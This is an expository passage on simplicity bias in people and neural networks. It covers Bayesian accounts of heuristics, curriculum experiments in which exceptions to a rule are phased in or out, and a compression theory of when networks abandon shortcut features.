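### Is it ever best to ignore information?

The success of take-the-best led some psychologists to argue that ignoring information can be an advantage in itself. Parpart, Jones and Love disagree in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They argue that regression does badly on new cases because it gives the data too much weight, and that the remedy is to reduce that weight rather than discard some of the data.

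Their argument starts with ridge regression, which adds the penalty on squared weights that Ng studied, multiplied by a number θ. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ corresponds to a stronger prior belief that the weights are small. Suppose the learner also knows which way each feature points, for example that an extra bedroom never lowers the price of a house. As θ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and become more equal. Only their relative sizes matter when comparing two houses, so in the limit the learner counts the features in favour of each house.

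Parpart and colleagues' second model has a prior that discounts correlations between features, such as between a house's floor area and its number of bedrooms. As this prior becomes infinitely strong, the model turns into take-the-best. Both simple methods are therefore extreme cases of Bayesian learning, in which some of the evidence cannot affect what the learner believes.

Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the priors on the 20 problems that Czerlinski and colleagues had used. A prior of intermediate strength worked best on every problem, for both models. They also found that whether take-the-best beat ordinary regression depended on the amount of training data. When both methods predicted which of two houses cost more, take-the-best did better after 20 comparisons, but regression did better after 100. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) likewise report that, when comparing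 the sizes of cities, take-the-best had its clearest advantage when it had few cities to learn from.

These results show that simple methods do not outperform every method that uses more information. They still support a preference for simple rules when examples are scarce, because a simple rule is a rough substitute for a sensible prior. Parpart and colleagues do not consider how much computation each method takes. They accept that the intermediate models may be too hard for people to use, in which case take-the-best might be the best method people can manage.

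### A rule that is right three times out of four

These studies measure the accuracy of a finished rule, but a simple rule can also affect what a learner discovers next. In the experiments with dots, people kept favouring the simpler shape even when this could only cause mistakes. A simple rule that is mostly right might be even harder to give up.

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a Type V problem in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They recruited 207 people online to sort "good" bugs from "bad" ones. The bugs varied in wings, antennae and body pattern. For someone whose rule depended on the wings, wing shape gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions.

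People completed five blocks of 48 trials with feedback, then a short test without it. Every group saw the same total number of exceptions, but the timing differed. In the ordinary order, a quarter of the trials in every block were exceptions. In the gradual order, the share rose from zero in the first block to half in the last. A third group had the gradual order in reverse.

Rubruck and colleagues compared each person's answers in each block with several possible strategies. In the third block of the ordinary order, 47.6 percent of people were following the bare rule, and 25.4 percent had learned both the rule and its exceptions. In the first block, people were right about the exceptions 44 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the bare rule gives the wrong answer for every exception.

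The table shows what people were doing in the final test.

| Order of examples | Rule and exceptions | Bare rule | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.4% | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| Exceptions phased in | 65.3% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Exceptions phased out | 19.4% | 56.9% | 23.6% |

Almost a third of the people in the ordinary group therefore ended up with a rule that was right only three times out of four. But the bare rule seems to have helped people reach the full answer. In the ordinary order, 30.4 percent of people following the bare rule had learned the exceptions by the next block, compared with 11.5 percent of people doing anything else. The gradual order let people find the rule before they had to deal with the exceptions, and it improved their accuracy on both.

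The gradual order also gave people a stronger reason to look beyond the rule. By the last block, half of the trials were exceptions, so the rule alone was no better than guessing. In the ordinary order, it was still right 75 percent of the time, which some people may have thought good enough. When the exceptions were phased out, the rule alone was always right by the end, and people may have forgotten the exceptions or assumed they no longer applied.

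A first rule may still influence people after they have learned the full answer. In an earlier experiment, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *From simple to complex*) studied 20 people who had mastered a problem where all three features were equally useful at first. When the researchers later hid one feature of each object, people relied most on the features they had relied on while learning. This could be an effect of the first rule, or people may have found the same feature most noticeable throughout.

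### Why dropped features are hard to recover

Rubruck and colleagues base their explanation of these results on how artificial neural networks learn. Training first strengthens whatever predicts the most labels. A feature that seems useless early on has almost no effect inside the network, so the network is slow to learn about it later.

A simplified network shows why. Suppose a feature affects the answer through two connections in a row, with weights a and b, so its influence is ab. Training changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so for the same error, the feature's influence changes at a rate proportional to a² + b². If both weights are 0.01, the influence changes 10,000 times more slowly than if both are 1.

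Learners can easily drop features they need in a Type V problem. Antennae and body pattern are each useless alone and matter only for identifying the exceptions, so a learner who has found the wing rule has no obvious reason to keep attending to them.

To test this explanation, Rubruck and colleagues trained 207 small networks, each on the sequence of bugs that one participant had seen. The networks also learned the rule before the exceptions. At the final test, 51 percent of those trained in the gradual order had learned both, compared with 41 percent in the ordinary order and 29 percent when the exceptions were phased out. The networks were likely to resemble people somewhat, because the researchers had chosen their learning rate and noise level to match people's average accuracy. But the gradual order improved the networks' accuracy on exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings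 they tried.

Early in training, the networks internally represented all eight bugs as points close to a single line, arranged by how the rule classified them. The two exceptions later moved away from this line, and they moved further when training followed the gradual order. Networks whose final points were more spread out were more accurate on the exceptions.

The networks benefited less than people from the gradual order overall. It made them slightly less accurate on the bugs that followed the rule, whereas people became more accurate on those too. The networks were partly forgetting what they hadn't seen recently. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network an extra block with the ordinary mixture of bugs, the drop in accuracy on rule-following bugs disappeared, and so did the harm from phasing exceptions out. The benefit of phasing them in shrank but remained. People had no extra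 block, so their poor results after the exceptions were phased out may also be partly due to what they had seen last.

If the gradual order works by drawing learners' attention back to features they had dropped, it should help most when they have dropped more of them. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned about a different set of bugs. Some learned a one-feature rule, which encouraged them to ignore the other two features. The rest learned an exclusive-or rule, which required them to attend to two features. Everyone then worked on a new Type V problem. The table shows how many people had learned both the rule and its exceptions by the last block.

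| Earlier training | Ordinary order | Exceptions phased in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule | 41.7% | 78.8% | 37.1 points |
| Exclusive-or rule | 51.4% | 73.4% | 22.0 points |

As predicted, the gradual order helped more after one-feature training. In that group, it most helped the people who had come to attend most strongly to the relevant feature, judging by their response times.

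The result fits other explanations too. People who have just learned a one-feature rule may expect another, or try one-feature rules first out of habit. In the ordinary order, this could lead them to settle for the one-feature rule alone. In the gradual order, they would find the rule quickly, while it still had no exceptions, and the first exceptions would then stand out.

Networks provide better evidence for Rubruck and colleagues' explanation because researchers can control what changes inside them. Earlier one-feature training also increased the benefit of the gradual order in networks, but not when the researchers froze the layer that represents the bugs and let only the final connections learn. The increase therefore depended on the networks changing how they represented the features. Nobody has shown this for people, since Rubruck and colleagues measured only participants' answers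 and response times.

### When more examples should change the rule

In the bug experiments, the simple rule was incomplete, but it remained correct for six of the bugs. A simple feature can also be misleading if it happens to match the category only in the training examples. Machine learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut. For example, a network may learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them and then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

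Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a theory of when a network will give up a shortcut. They assume that the network behaves as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. If L is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, N is the number of examples, and c is the average number of bits needed to record each correct label for someone who knows the rule, then

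total length = L + N × c.

A complex rule has a larger L, but if it predicts the labels better, it has a smaller c. It gives the shorter total once

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (c_simple − c_complex).

Suppose a rule based on the background takes 20 bits to describe and is right 80 percent of the time in training, while a rule based on the bird takes 500 bits and is right 95 percent of the time. Encoding each label then takes 0.72 bits with the simple rule and 0.29 with the complex one, so the network should switch to the complex rule after about 1,100 examples. A more accurate simple rule would delay the switch. If the background rule were right 90 percent of the time, the network would need about 2,600 examples.

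More data can also make a network perform worse outside its training data. This can happen when the most reliable feature is simple, and a more complex feature predicts the training labels better but fails elsewhere. The network will then use the simple feature when trained on a moderate number of examples, but switch to the complex one when trained on many more. In this case, a preference for simplicity protects the network from relying on the complex feature.

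Marty and colleagues tested both cases with networks that classified handwritten digits as below or above 5. The shape of the digit was the reliable feature. In the first case, the shortcut was the digit's colour. In the second, it was a small pattern at the edge of the image, which the network could use only by memorising many different patterns.

The networks switched from colour to shape, and from shape to the patterns, at about the predicted number of examples. Across all versions of the task, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. As predicted, networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable, and took longer to start using the patterns when there were more of them to memorise. But the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt change. Marty and colleagues point out that real problems often have several partly useful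 features, which the theory doesn't yet cover.

The researchers measured a rule's length by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the extra errors made before learning was complete, which makes the strong correlation less surprising. Under this measure, a rule is complex if networks learn it slowly, whatever the length of its shortest formula. The theory's main achievement is predicting how this slowness trades off against accuracy, not explaining why some features take longer to learn.

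The theory also doesn't explain why the order of examples matters. In the first bug experiment, every group saw the same mixture of bugs over the 240 trials. A learner who remembered them all and looked for the shortest description would reach the same answer in any order. A Bayesian learner with perfect memory would too, unless it suspected that the rule might change. But the order did change the answers that people and networks reached, so those answers depended partly on the rules they had learned along the way.

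### Predictive features that people ignore

People and networks may also start with different features. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right, so location predicted the category as well as shape did. The network learned to use location and failed when the shapes appeared elsewhere, whereas people have a strong intuition to use shape.

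For someone who sees shape as a feature, shape is also the simpler choice, because the location rule combines two features, left/right and top/bottom, by exclusive-or, as in a Type II problem. But a network that starts from individual pixels has no feature for shape, so location may be easier for it to learn.

Networks can also perform well using details that people pay little attention to. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes one that classified small patches of a picture separately and added up the results. It did not use information about how the patches fitted together, but still recognised objects with surprising accuracy.

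People lose little by ignoring such features if shape is enough, and doing so protects them when the other features stop being reliable. They can lose a lot when the ignored features are useful and independent, like the amoebas' partly reliable legs.

People can also miss a useful feature because it used to be useless. Rubruck and colleagues cite experiments in which people first learned that colour was irrelevant to a visual judgment. When colour later began to predict the correct answer perfectly, people could go hundreds of trials without noticing. They were right to ignore colour at first, but because they had stopped checking it, they had little chance of discovering the change.
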